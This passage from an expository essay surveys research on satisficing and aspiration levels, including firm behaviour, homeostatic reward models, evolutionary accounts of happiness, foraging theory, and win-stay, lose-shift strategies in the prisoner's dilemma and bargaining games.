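Simon's idea has had its largest following in research on firms. Organisation researchers known as the Carnegie School hold that managers compare the firm's results with an aspiration level based on its own past performance and that of its peers. When results fall short, managers look for something to change, starting close to the problem and searching more widely if necessary. They adopt the first change that seems good enough. When results meet the aspiration level, they see no need to look.

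A maximising firm would consider a new product whenever the expected profit exceeded the cost of developing it, whether or not this year had been better than last. But poor results can also give a maximiser a reason to search, because if every rival makes more money, there is probably a better way to run the business. To distinguish maximisers from firms that settle for enough, researchers need to find a change in behaviour around the aspiration level itself, since both kinds of firm may search more when they do badly.

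Greve (2023), in *Structuring the situation*, counts well over 200 studies that test the theory, most of them using profit as a share of assets. Firms whose profits fall below the aspiration level spend more on research, launch products, buy assets, and change their strategies or alliances. Studies of narrower goals find that firms that lose market share change their position in the market, and firms that have accidents improve their safety. Greve considers the research on satisficing on profit very successful, and the number of studies makes the evidence hard to dismiss.

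Other parts of the theory have less support. There is little evidence that firms look for solutions close to the problem first, except in cases like safety, where the place to look is obvious. Pharmaceutical firms do fit the theory, since they move on to more distant ideas when research goes slowly. Unprofitable airlines with poor safety records bought more of the safer aircraft, though we might expect them to wait until they could afford them. Greve suggests that their managers may have seen the two problems together as a threat to the airline's survival.

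It is also unclear whose standard these studies measure. Greve says there is little evidence that individual employees satisfice on the goals their employers set. A manager may stop looking for improvements once profits match last year's because she is satisfied, or because higher profits wouldn't increase her bonus. In the second case, the firm satisfices because she is trying to get the most pay for her effort.

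Aspiration levels based on peers also make it harder for everyone to be satisfied at once. Suppose three firms earn 4, 6 and 8 per cent on their assets, and each aspires to the average of the other two. The first falls short of its aspiration level of 7 per cent and starts to search, while the other two are satisfied. If the search raises the first firm's return to 10 per cent, the second firm's aspiration level rises from 6 to 9 per cent, and it becomes dissatisfied although its own profits haven't changed. All three firms are satisficing, but they can all be satisfied only if they earn the same return.

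Standards based on past performance can also be unstable. In Wall's simulations of managers who satisfice, when the managers' decisions affected one another more, their aspiration levels rose and fell and they searched more intensely.

### Choices and costs that leave no record

The piano seller's calls had a known price, but nobody records how hard another hour in the rain is on a taxi driver, or what someone who wants children gives up by dating for another year. Without that information, we can't calculate when a maximiser would stop. Farber could use earnings records to rule out one explanation for the missing taxis, but he had to infer that drivers dislike the rain. Records of what people gained can also be incomplete. Researchers knew the graduates' salaries but not their working conditions.

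Options that people turned down are harder still to recover. Todd and Miller report that after his first wife died in 1611, the astronomer Johannes Kepler investigated eleven possible wives in two years. His friends favoured the fourth, who had high status and a tempting dowry, but she rejected him because he had kept her waiting too long. He married the fifth. From the marriage record alone, he would seem to have met five women and stopped at the first who was good enough. We know only from a letter he wrote that he looked at eleven and went back to an earlier one.

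Even divorce is ambiguous evidence of whether someone settled for less than they wanted. According to Todd and Miller, the economists Frey and Eichenberger took divorce and unhappy marriages as signs that people don't search for long enough. Some divorces may well follow from a hasty choice. But a woman might also leave a husband who had been good enough because he changed, because her standards rose, or because she met someone she had always wanted more. Only in the last case had she been settling for less than she wanted, and the court record would probably look the same in all three.

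## Biology of wants that stop and wants that do not

Thirst is easier to study than what people want from a marriage, because we can see what satisfies it. A court record can't show what would have been enough for someone who left one. The body keeps the concentration of its blood close to a particular level, called a set point. A woman who comes home from a long run has moved away from hers, so she wants water. She stops after a few glasses, although another would be easy to get. Hunger and the control of body temperature follow the same broad pattern.

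Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this pattern into a mathematical model. They measure how far each quantity that the body regulates is from its set point, and combine the gaps into one number, the drive:

D = (Σ |h*_i − h_i|^n)^(1/m)

Here h_i is the current level of quantity i, h*_i is its set point, and n and m control how steeply the drive grows as the gaps widen. The reward from eating or drinking something is how much it lowers D.

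Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and the runner is five glasses short of water but lacks nothing else. D is then the square of her shortage. The first glass lowers D from 25 to 16, a reward of 9. The next four glasses bring rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1. A sixth would take her past the set point and bring a reward of −1. Rewards shrink like this whenever n is greater than m and m is greater than 1.

Other needs also affect how much a glass is worth. If she is three glasses short and not hungry, the next glass is worth 5. If she is also four units short of food, the same glass lowers D only from about 18.4 to 16.5, so it is worth about 1.9. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

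The runner in this model maximises reward, but her want for water is satiable. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that gets as much reward as it can, counting later rewards for less than earlier ones, also keeps its body as close as it can to its set points. This result depends on the discount. Without it, an animal that let itself get thirsty and then drank would lose 1 and gain 1, coming out even. If the later reward counts for only 0.9, the animal ends up worse off, so it has no reason to get thirsty on purpose.

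Keramati and Gutkin picked values of n and m to reproduce behaviour already recorded, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. But the model also helps explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and added a yellow one, which sent water to the mouths of one group and through a tube into the stomachs of another. The first group learned to peck the yellow key and pecked less as they filled up. The second group never learned to, although the water would have relieved their thirst. Yet when other animals got some water by each route, the total amount determined when they stopped.

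Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate from taste how well a food or drink will meet their needs, long before the body absorbs it. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. So even when a want has a definite stopping point, an animal can pursue something that will never bring it to that point.

### Careers and savings as set points

*Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) proposes that people pursue many of their goals in much the same way. A student who decides to become a lawyer chooses a state she wants to reach, without comparing every life she might lead. She then values each step, such as passing an exam, by how much closer it brings her to that state. She may also have set points for money, health and professional standing, and attend to whichever is furthest from its set point. If this is right, a great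 many human wants can be fully satisfied, as the LessWrong commenter's argument requires.

Juechems and Summerfield support the idea with an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. They were paid for whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. People gave about equal weight to the number of animals on offer and to which kind they were short of. Activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how much a choice evened out the two numbers.

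However, the pay rule made balance profitable, so someone who only wanted money would have behaved similarly. Participants could also keep earning more by adding one of each animal, so they never reached a point where they had enough. Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary.

They raise several objections to their own proposal. One is that getting richer doesn't always reduce the desire for more. They answer with the 1997 study of taxi drivers who seemed to stop work once they reached a daily earnings target, but Farber's later data on every New York taxi trip have weakened that example. They also accept that animals will work for treats they don't need, and that people eat more dessert when they are already full. Finally, they admit that they don't know where goals come from. The set point for water is probably innate, but a goal such as climbing a mountain may come from friends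 or advertising.

Another problem is that a set point, such as having the longest yacht in the harbour, may be within reach of only a few people. Set points can also move. Juechems and Summerfield allow that people may base their target on a running average of what they have had before, in which case getting more will raise it.

### Wanting more than one enjoys

Some of the desire for money may come from needs that have limits, even though no organ fills up with money. Animals prepare for needs they don't yet have. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave animals a signal each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the signal then came without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to compensate in advance. People who save for old age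 also act ahead of a need. They can't know how long they will live or how ill they will be, so it is hard to name a sum that is certainly enough. A reliable pension might satisfy them even if no amount of savings would.

Status is different because other people can change what it takes to reach it. Someone in tenth place who wants to be fifth has to overtake five others and then stay ahead of them. The surveys of income rank couldn't show how many people want status for its own sake.

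Addiction may separate wanting a drug from enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brains of some rats. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they still licked their lips as other rats do. Raising dopamine activity made rats work harder for sugar, but they didn't show more signs of enjoying it. Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that drugs can make the brain's system for wanting oversensitive, so that an addict craves a drug more and more while liking it no better, or even less.

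A smoker in this condition can get every cigarette he wants and still not be content. This is another reason not to use the happiness surveys to infer how much money people want.

Repetition can weaken some wants without meeting any need. Habituation means responding less to something the more often it comes. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, a 2014 paper, applies this idea to rewards in general, where a reward is anything that strengthens the behaviour that produces it. A family that tires of cards after the tenth game of the evening may well want to play again the next day.

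All this makes it harder to defend the claim, made by one of Jobst Heitzig's critics, that people maximise the reward their brains register. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers whether artificial intelligence should aim to give people what is rewarding to them. He points out that researchers are unsure how pleasure relates to reward, and that people appear to learn what to value through several systems. If those systems reward different things, there is no single human reward function to maximise.

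### A gauge that resets

Natural selection spreads traits whose carriers leave more descendants than others do, and no number of descendants is enough to end the process. But the wants it produces can still have limits. Thirst stops because too much water is harmful, so an animal that stops drinking when it has had enough will leave more offspring than one that keeps going. To explain an endless want by selection, we have to show how the endless wanting itself would have helped animals reproduce.

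Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, offer such an explanation. They treat happiness as a gauge that people use to compare their options, and assume that the gauge has upper and lower limits and that people can't detect very small differences on it.

Suppose a woman gathering fruit can choose between a tree that yields 50 pieces on average and one that yields 52. If her happiness rises evenly from 0 to 1 as her harvest goes from nothing to 1,000 pieces, the difference between the trees is 0.002, which may be too small for her to feel. If it instead rises evenly from 0 to 1 between 40 and 60 pieces, the difference is 0.1, and she can easily tell which tree is better. But in a rich season, when the trees yield about 500 pieces, her happiness would be 1 with either tree, so it would help her choose only if that narrow range moved up with the harvest.

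In a 2005 draft, Rayo and Becker worked out the best gauge of this kind. In the limiting case, happiness is low below a reference point and high at or above it. The reference point is the amount the person should expect to get by choosing as well as possible. If conditions carry over from one year to the next, last year's harvest is the best guide to this amount. If neighbours face the same weather, their harvests are informative too. When both are true, the reference point is

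last year's own harvest + (neighbours' average this year − neighbours' average last year)

Say she gathered 50 last year and 55 this year, while her neighbours' average rose from 70 to 80. Her reference point is 60, so she is unhappy although she has more than before. If all the harvests stay the same next year, her reference point will be 55 and she will be happy again. Her neighbours' improvement made her unhappy, but she gets used to their being richer. In Goetz's account, by contrast, status seekers would go on minding for as long as they were behind.

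The model implies that a larger harvest will not make everybody feel satisfied. When people choose as well as they can, only luck decides whether they reach their reference points. If good and bad luck are equally likely, half of them fall short each year, however large the harvest is. This result concerns feelings of satisfaction, though, and a woman whose reference point has risen may still be glad that her children have enough to eat. She would be unlikely to agree to go back to the smaller harvest.

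Rayo and Becker also use the word "satisficing" for the set of options so close to the best that the person can't tell them apart. She picks one at random. In the terms used earlier, this is a claim about limits, because she would take the best option if she could recognise it.

A woman may also fail to foresee that her reference point will reset, just as Easterlin thought people fail to foresee changes in their aspirations. Natural selection could favor this failure because, in one version of the model, a woman who foresaw the reset might gather less this year to make next year's reference point easier to reach.

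Rayo and Becker assume that evolution produced the gauge best suited to hunter-gatherer life and that people still have it. They show that a resetting gauge would have been useful if happiness has the two defects, but they don't show that this is why people's aspirations rise.

### Programs that were hard to please

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an advantage that doesn't depend on a faulty gauge. They simulated simple programs that learned by trial and error to find food on a grid of squares. Each step on the food square scored a point, and most other squares scored nothing. The researchers judged every program by its points, but let some programs learn from a different signal:

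signal = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the number of points from the last step, Q is the program's learned estimate of that move's value, and ρ is an aspiration level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and the aspiration level that earned the most points. The table gives the average scores of the best programs of each type.

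| Setting, on a grid of 7 by 7 squares | Points only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the program can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Program moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes corner every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helped because it made the programs explore. A program that learned only from points registered an empty square as 0, the same as an unvisited square, so it often returned to squares it had already visited. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square registered as −0.9 and the program moved on to new squares. When it found the food, which registered as 0.1, it stayed. This is close to Simon's account of search.

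Aspirations also helped when the food moved. A program that learned only from points valued the old food square so highly that it stayed there after the food had gone. The programs with aspirations had never valued the square as much, and left sooner.

The same mechanism had drawbacks. On a larger grid, where food was harder to find, a program with a fixed aspiration level sometimes learned to avoid food. Each meal sent it back to squares it had come to rate as very bad, so it took long detours on the way to the next one. In a simplified version of this task, lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through raised the average score from 132 to 145.

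Dubey and colleagues then gave programs a choice of ten slot machines. When the machines paid nearly the same, programs with an aspiration level scored no better than those without one, but registered much lower rewards. When the payouts drifted constantly, the program whose aspiration level rose at every step earned the most, about 34,600 points, compared with 32,200 for a program without an aspiration level and 30,900 for a program with a fixed one. Yet the top program's registered reward kept falling, because its aspiration level rose faster than its winnings.

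If we call this registered reward happiness, as Dubey and colleagues do for the sake of argument, the most successful programs were often somewhat unhappy. Selection could therefore favour people who are never content for long. However, programs could also do well without constant dissatisfaction. With ten machines whose payouts didn't change, a standard method that tracks the uncertainty about each machine scored higher than any of the programs with aspirations.

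The researchers also chose the aspiration levels themselves, and no program had information about another's results. The simulations therefore show how rising aspirations can help a simple learner in a changing world, but they don't explain why anyone would want to do better than their neighbours.

### Do animals settle for enough food?

Biologists have also disagreed about satisficing. In standard foraging theory, animals maximize the energy they gain per hour. A bee, for example, should leave a clump of flowers once it is collecting nectar more slowly than its average for the whole meadow, including flying time. In 1992 David Ward argued that biologists should consider satisficing as an alternative, in which animals feed well enough to meet their needs. Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill replied a year later and questioned whether it was an alternative.

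An animal that gathers less food than it could may still be optimising something broader. A mouse that leaves half the seeds in an open field may be maximising its chance of surviving where there are hawks. This explanation is good only if a biologist can measure the danger and predict when the mouse will leave.

Yohay Carmel and Yakov Ben-Haim suggested a more definite kind of satisficing in 2005. Their forager needs a certain amount of food and chooses the option that would still provide that amount if the forager's estimates were badly wrong. Suppose a sparrow needs 10 seeds before dark. It expects 12 from the bush it is in, give or take 1, and 16 from a bush across the field, give or take 4. The first estimate can be wrong by twice its usual error before the sparrow goes short, and the second by only one and a half times. The sparrow therefore stays, although it expects fewer seeds there.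 Carmel and Ben-Haim thought this could explain why animals often stay in one place longer than the standard theory predicts.

The sparrow needs a certain number of seeds, but it still maximises its margin for error. If its errors follow a bell curve, doing so also maximises its chance of surviving the night, which is about 98 per cent in the near bush and 93 per cent in the far one.

A need for a minimum amount can also make animals take risks. Juechems and Summerfield mention birds that take more risks when feeding at dusk to survive a cold night. Suppose our sparrow needs 10 seeds to live until morning, and can either get 8 for certain or gamble on an even chance of 12 or nothing. The gamble yields only 6 seeds on average, but it is the only choice that gives the sparrow any chance of survival.

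Ward's opponents could call this optimising and his supporters satisficing, and both would be partly right. The bird settles for enough seeds because selection favours birds that survive. To find out whether 10 seeds are all it wants, we would have to offer it more when it was safe, warm and already fed.

### Is it a sign of illness to pursue one thing?

The commenter on LessWrong said that a mind that pursues only one value is probably unhealthy. Addiction is the most obvious evidence for this. Juechems and Summerfield can describe it in their model as one goal dominating all the others. The DSM-5, American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, counts giving up important activities because of a drug as one sign of addiction. It also lists devotion to work at the expense of leisure and friendships among the signs of obsessive-compulsive personality disorder.

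However, neither sign is necessary for a diagnosis. The manual lists eleven signs of addiction and requires two within a year, so a man who keeps up with his family and hobbies can still qualify if he craves alcohol and repeatedly fails to cut down. For the personality disorder, it requires four of eight signs.

Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, and some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, about 17 per cent of those taking these drugs had at least one such problem, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but doctors report that the behaviour often fades when patients reduce the dose. In these patients, a want that seemed to have no limit probably came from a disturbance in the brain.

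This doesn't show that everyone who pursues one thing is ill. Psychiatrists generally diagnose a disorder only if the behaviour causes distress or interferes with the person's life. A happy, employed mathematician who neglects everything except mathematics will probably never see a psychiatrist. If we look only at people with a diagnosis, the single-minded ones will be unhappy or struggling, because that is partly why they were diagnosed.

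Illness can also take the opposite form. People with severe depression may want hardly anything, and people in a manic episode may start a business, a novel and several love affairs in the same week. Healthy people are often single-minded for short periods. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a large enough shortage of water makes everything else nearly worthless to a person until they drink.

The commenter's remark also confuses wanting only one thing with wanting it without limit. A stamp collector who spends thirty years looking for one rare stamp may neglect much else, but she will stop when she finds it. The clinical evidence suggests that some endless wants are symptoms, but it gives no reason to think so of a banker who has a happy family and many friends and still never feels he has enough money.

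## Evolutionary game theory

The commenter on LessWrong also claimed that putting one value far above the rest is unlikely to be an evolutionarily stable strategy. Whether a behaviour lasts depends partly on how other people behave, since a habit that works among honest neighbours may ruin someone among cheats. Evolutionary game theory studies this with simple games in which players' payoffs depend on what they and others do. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, because their users have more offspring or other players copy them.

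Most work on satisficing in this field uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximize their own score in a single round get 1 point each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

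### Win-stay, lose-shift

If the same two people play many rounds, they can react to the previous round. Players who follow win-stay, lose-shift repeat their previous move if its payoff met their aspiration level, and otherwise switch. The table shows what two such players do next if they have the same aspiration level.

| Aspiration level | After both cooperate | After only one defects | After both defect | Long-run points per round |
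|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both defect | 3 or 1, depending on the start |
| 2 | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate | 3 |
| 4 | Both defect | Both defect | Both cooperate | 2 |

At an aspiration level of 2, two defectors are disappointed with 1 point each, so both switch to cooperating and continue because they then get 3 points each. If only one defects, the cooperator is disappointed with 0 and switches to defecting, while the defector is satisfied with 5 and keeps defecting. Both then defect for one round before switching to cooperation, so from any start they cooperate by the third round.

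With an aspiration level of 0.5, two defectors are satisfied with 1 point and keep defecting. Two cooperators are also satisfied, but if either defects once by mistake, both end up defecting for good. With an aspiration level of 4, players are dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation, so they swing between cooperating and defecting and average 2 points. They do worse than players who aspire to 2, but better than players who aspire to 0.5 and get stuck defecting.

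The good result at 2 also requires both players to reconsider at the same time. If only one can revise in each round, two defectors never reach mutual cooperation. If one of them tries cooperating, she gets 0 while her partner gets 5 and has no reason to change, so she goes back to defecting.

*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) simulated populations of players who cooperated with different probabilities after different outcomes. New strategies arose by mutation, and successful ones spread. Win-stay, lose-shift unexpectedly did better than tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy at the time, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

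Win-stay, lose-shift has two advantages over tit-for-tat. First, it corrects mistakes. When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until there is another accident. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift at an aspiration level of 2 are cooperating again two rounds later. Second, it exploits players who always cooperate, because a player who defects against one by accident gets 5 and keeps defecting. This keeps unconditional cooperators rare, which helps to protect cooperation in the long run. In a population of tit-for-tat players, they do as well as anyone and can become common by chance, after which defectors can exploit them.

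The rule is weaker against people who always defect. It cooperates with them every other round and averages half a point per round, whereas tit-for-tat gets 1 after the first round. The defector averages 3, exactly what two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn by cooperating with each other. But a cooperating pair loses five points in total whenever one of them makes a mistake. So with these payoffs, a rare defector does slightly better than everyone else, and the exact rule isn't evolutionarily stable. A player who sometimes keeps defecting after mutual defection lowers a constant defector's score, which may help explain why probabilistic versions did well in the simulations.

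Win-stay, lose-shift holds up better when cooperation is worth more. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Two cooperators each get b − c per round, while a constant defector gets b from a win-stay, lose-shift player every other round, or b/2 on average. The defector does worse if b is more than twice c. Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007), in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, found a similar threshold for the benefit of cooperation in finite populations whose members make mistakes. Selection favoured constant defection below the threshold and win-stay, lose-shift above it. It never favoured tit-for-tat, but the presence of tit-for-tat players lowered the threshold. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* allowed a wider range of strategies. A variant of win-stay, lose-shift prevailed when cooperating lowered a player's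 payoff only a little, and defection prevailed when the loss was three times as large.

Without gains to share, no aspiration level would help. If two friends bet on a coin toss and both aspire to come out ahead, each toss will disappoint one of them.

As with the laboratory cutoffs, a player with an aspiration level of 2 may still want more than 2 points. Under the rule, if she gets 5 by exploiting a partner, she keeps doing so.

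### Aspirations that follow experience

An aspiration level of 2 works because it lies between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A player who doesn't know the payoffs is unlikely to start there, so Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, let aspirations move towards the payoffs players have been getting, with an occasional random jump. Players switch only when a payoff falls short of their aspirations, and are more likely to switch when the shortfall is larger. If aspirations move slowly enough and jumps are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

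For example, suppose two people are defecting and each aspires to 1 point. One person's aspiration level jumps to 1.5, so she tries cooperating. Her partner gets 5, so his aspiration level rises too. When she goes back to defecting, 1 point no longer satisfies either of them, and they keep switching until they happen to cooperate in the same round. Then both get 3 and are satisfied. A jump can also disrupt cooperation, but since both people's aspirations stay above 1 for a long time, mutual defection doesn't satisfy them and they can return to cooperating.

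If aspirations fell quickly, the players could get stuck in mutual defection. Suppose that after each round a player's new aspiration level is halfway between the old one and the latest payoff. Three rounds of mutual defection would lower it from 3 to 1.25, leaving the player little reason to switch. So this model depends on people being slow to settle for less. It also describes the eventual outcome between the same two players, which may take a very long time to reach.

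In *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games* (1994), Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray earlier required aspirations to match players' long-run payoffs. Two people who aspire to 4 but average 2 fail that test. Two defectors who expect 1 pass it, as do two cooperators who expect 3, so realistic expectations alone don't lead people to cooperate.

In *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels*, Posch, Pichler and Sigmund (1998) asked when changes in aspirations, through learning or natural selection, would lead satisficers to an efficient outcome. Their mathematical results for two-player, two-move games suggest that in many social situations a rule based only on one's own payoff isn't enough.

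Suppose two drivers arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge every morning, and both follow win-stay, lose-shift. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both go or both wait, they get nothing. Each has an aspiration level of 2, below the 2.5 they could average by taking turns. The driver who waited on Monday is disappointed and goes on Tuesday, while the one who went on Monday is satisfied and goes again. They block each other, so both wait on Wednesday and both go on Thursday. If each were satisfied with 1 point, the same driver would wait every morning. To take turns, a driver would have to give way after a good result, but under win-stay, lose-shift a satisfied driver always repeats the same choice.

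High aspirations do no such harm when the same outcome is best for everyone. Two friends who want to eat together and prefer the same restaurant have no reason to settle for a worse one. Pazgal (1997) found that satisficers in such games very probably reach the best outcome if they start with high enough aspirations. Kim (1999), in *Satisficing and optimality in 2×2 common interest games*, found the same when aspirations start close to the best payoff and adjust slowly, although it takes longer if aiming for the best outcome is risky. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players who aspire to 4 can be satisfied only by leaving their partner worse off.

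Satisficers can also reach an efficient outcome and still have conflicting interests over who gets what. Napel (2002) studied a small version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In the long run, his satisficers stopped wasting money on refusals, but they didn't favour any particular division. Players who were slow to lower their aspirations, and slow to change their behaviour when badly disappointed, got more on average.

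### Whole populations

The word "aspiration" also appears in models of larger populations, but it doesn't always mean a level that counts as good enough. It does in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Players on a network play against their neighbours, and one player at a time compares their average payoff with a fixed aspiration level. A larger shortfall makes the player more likely to switch strategies, but only slightly, because of the paper's assumption that payoffs have little influence on what people do.

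Under this assumption, a player's neighbours are about equally likely to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs used above, a cooperator therefore averages 1.5 points (the mean of 3 and 0) and a defector averages 3 (the mean of 5 and 1). Players are more satisfied when they defect, so defection becomes more common. This is true for every network and every set of aspiration levels, as long as a player's aspiration level doesn't depend on whether they are cooperating. Zhou and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 players matched the theory. Cooperation would become more common only if the reward for mutual cooperation were above 6, but then there would be no dilemma, because cooperating with a cooperator would earn more points than defecting.

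Cooperation can also win if people expect more when they defect. The condition is

3 + 0 > 5 + 1 − 2 × (defectors' aspiration level − cooperators' aspiration level)

so defectors would have to aspire to at least a little over 1.5 points more than cooperators. Perhaps people who take advantage of others get used to doing well, but aspirations in this model are fixed, so it can't show whether such a gap would arise.

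Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Individualised aspiration dynamics*, explain why the aspiration levels don't matter. When payoffs have little influence, whether cooperation is more common than defection depends on a sum of terms, some containing payoffs and others aspirations. If every payoff is the same, cooperating and defecting differ only in name, so neither can be more common. The aspiration terms must therefore add up to zero whatever people aspire to, which is possible only if each term is zero.

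This is very different from the result for two players, where the aspiration level alone decided the outcome. In that model, payoffs determined every switch, and both players could switch at once. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their result may fail when payoffs strongly affect behaviour.

In another group of models, players copy their neighbours. *Heterogeneous Aspirations Promote Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Perc and Wang, 2010) uses "aspiration" to mean a tendency to choose the most successful neighbours to copy. When the tendency was strong, cooperation did best if about half the players had it and the rest chose a neighbour at random. No player in this model has a level that counts as enough, so the model isn't evidence about satisficing.

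In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2012), players whose payoffs meet an aspiration level keep their strategy, and the others try to copy a neighbour's. At intermediate aspiration levels, nearly everyone cooperated even when defecting was very tempting. At high levels nobody was satisfied, and the boost to cooperation disappeared. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2021), Shi, Wei and colleagues let players' aspiration levels follow their own payoffs. The outcome depended on the starting aspiration levels, and when these were low, cooperators and defectors coexisted stably.

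People may also take their standard from how others are doing. In a model by Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999), members of a large population meet new partners every round and share one aspiration level, which follows something like the average payoff. In the long run, only some of them cooperate. For example, if the standard is exactly the average and people who fall short switch strategies at a rate proportional to their shortfall, then with the payoffs above, the population settles with about 31 per cent cooperating and an average of about 1.8 points. Only people whose partner cooperated are satisfied, so about 69 per cent are dissatisfied at any time.

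Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *The Cooperation Ceiling* finds that under two standard rules by which successful behaviour spreads, the share of cooperators never exceeds one half, no matter how large the return on cooperation. The ceiling doesn't apply to rules, such as aspiration rules, under which a player decides whether to switch based on their own payoff. But these rules don't guarantee that most people will cooperate, as Zhou and colleagues' result for the prisoner's dilemma shows.

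The other, *Evolution of cooperation in enterprise resource-sharing networks with dynamic participation* (2026), models firms that share resources and can drop out. Aspirations affect whether a firm takes part. Participation and cooperation were highest at intermediate aspiration levels. This resembles the result for two players, although the aspiration levels in the two models don't measure the same thing.

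### Do people follow these rules?

People repeat what worked, but not automatically. *Deliberately making miskates* reports experiments in which people played against opponents with exploitable habits. When people could exploit an opponent through repetition, they repeated their move after 80 per cent of wins and switched after 56 per cent of losses. When they could exploit an opponent through alternation, the figures were 37 and 38 per cent. People won at least 60 per cent of the time in both conditions. They seem to have learned when win-stay, lose-shift was useful rather than always following it.

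People can also react to disappointment by lowering their aspirations. In *Satisficing in sales competition*, Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) had people play sellers competing against one rival. Each stated how much to sell, how much they expected the rival to sell, and how much profit they aspired to. If they couldn't make that profit with the sales they had stated, they had to change one of the three. Most participants were satisficers, and they tended to change the aspiration and barely adjust their sales. Under win-stay, lose-shift, they would have kept the aspiration and changed their sales.

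Asking participants to name an aspiration may have encouraged them to use one, but most still satisficed in a second phase, when they could choose sales that didn't meet their aspirations.

Experiments with groups can test whether people copy successful neighbours. Zhou and colleagues cite a paper by Grujić and others that compares several such experiments, and its title reports "conditional cooperation and payoff irrelevance". People cooperated if their neighbours did, and paid little attention to who was earning most. This counts against the idea that people copy successful neighbours. It is also a problem for aspiration rules, because someone who ignores payoffs isn't comparing them with an aspiration level.

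What people look at may affect how they behave. In another experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite, van den Berg and others found that people who focused on the success of others behaved more selfishly. This fits Zhou and colleagues' theoretical result that cooperation can't evolve on any network under one common rule for copying successful neighbours. As they suggest, researchers could test the two kinds of rule by controlling what players can see or recording what they ask to see, because a player who never looks at other people's earnings can't be copying the highest earner.

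### Predicting fair offers from aspirations

Suleiman (2018), in *On gamesmen and fair men*, uses aspirations to explain why people who bargain over money make fairly generous offers. He measures a person's satisfaction as the ratio of what they get to what they aspire to, and predicts that bargainers will agree on the split that makes them equally satisfied.

Say the first player keeps a share x of the money and aspires to all of it. The second player aspires to as much as the first one keeps. They are equally satisfied when

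x / 1 = (1 − x) / x

which gives x² + x − 1 = 0, or x ≈ 0.618. The first player should keep about 62 per cent and offer 38. If the second player aspires to half the money instead, the first should keep two thirds.

Suleiman's division leaves both players equally satisfied, but neither gets what they aspired to. The first player aspires to 100 per cent and the second to 62 per cent, and each gets 62 per cent of what they aspired to.

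Suleiman tested the prediction on five earlier studies in which players took turns making offers while the money shrank. His prediction was closer to the average opening demand in every study than the standard theory, which assumes that players reason backwards from the last round. On the standard theory, if $5 shrinks to $1.25 after a refusal, the second player can't get more than $1.25 by refusing, so the first should demand $3.75, or 75 per cent. The table compares both predictions with the results of one experiment, by Neelin and others, for which the standard theory predicts the same demand for any number of rounds.

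| Rounds in the game | Average share demanded | Suleiman's prediction | Standard theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 51% | 62% | 75% |
| 5 | 65% | 62% | 75% |

Suleiman reports an error of 2.2 per cent here, but he calculated it from the average of all three games, in which demands that were too high and too low largely cancelled out. The average error for the separate games is about 14 per cent, still lower than the standard theory's 21 per cent.

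Averages also hide differences between people. In an earlier study by Binmore and others, the mean demand was 60 pence out of 100, close to the prediction of 62. Yet about 55 per cent of the demands were for 50 pence or less, and about 20 per cent were close to the standard theory's 75, which means that few people can have demanded the predicted amount. In two of the other studies, guessing an even split would have been more accurate than using Suleiman's formula.

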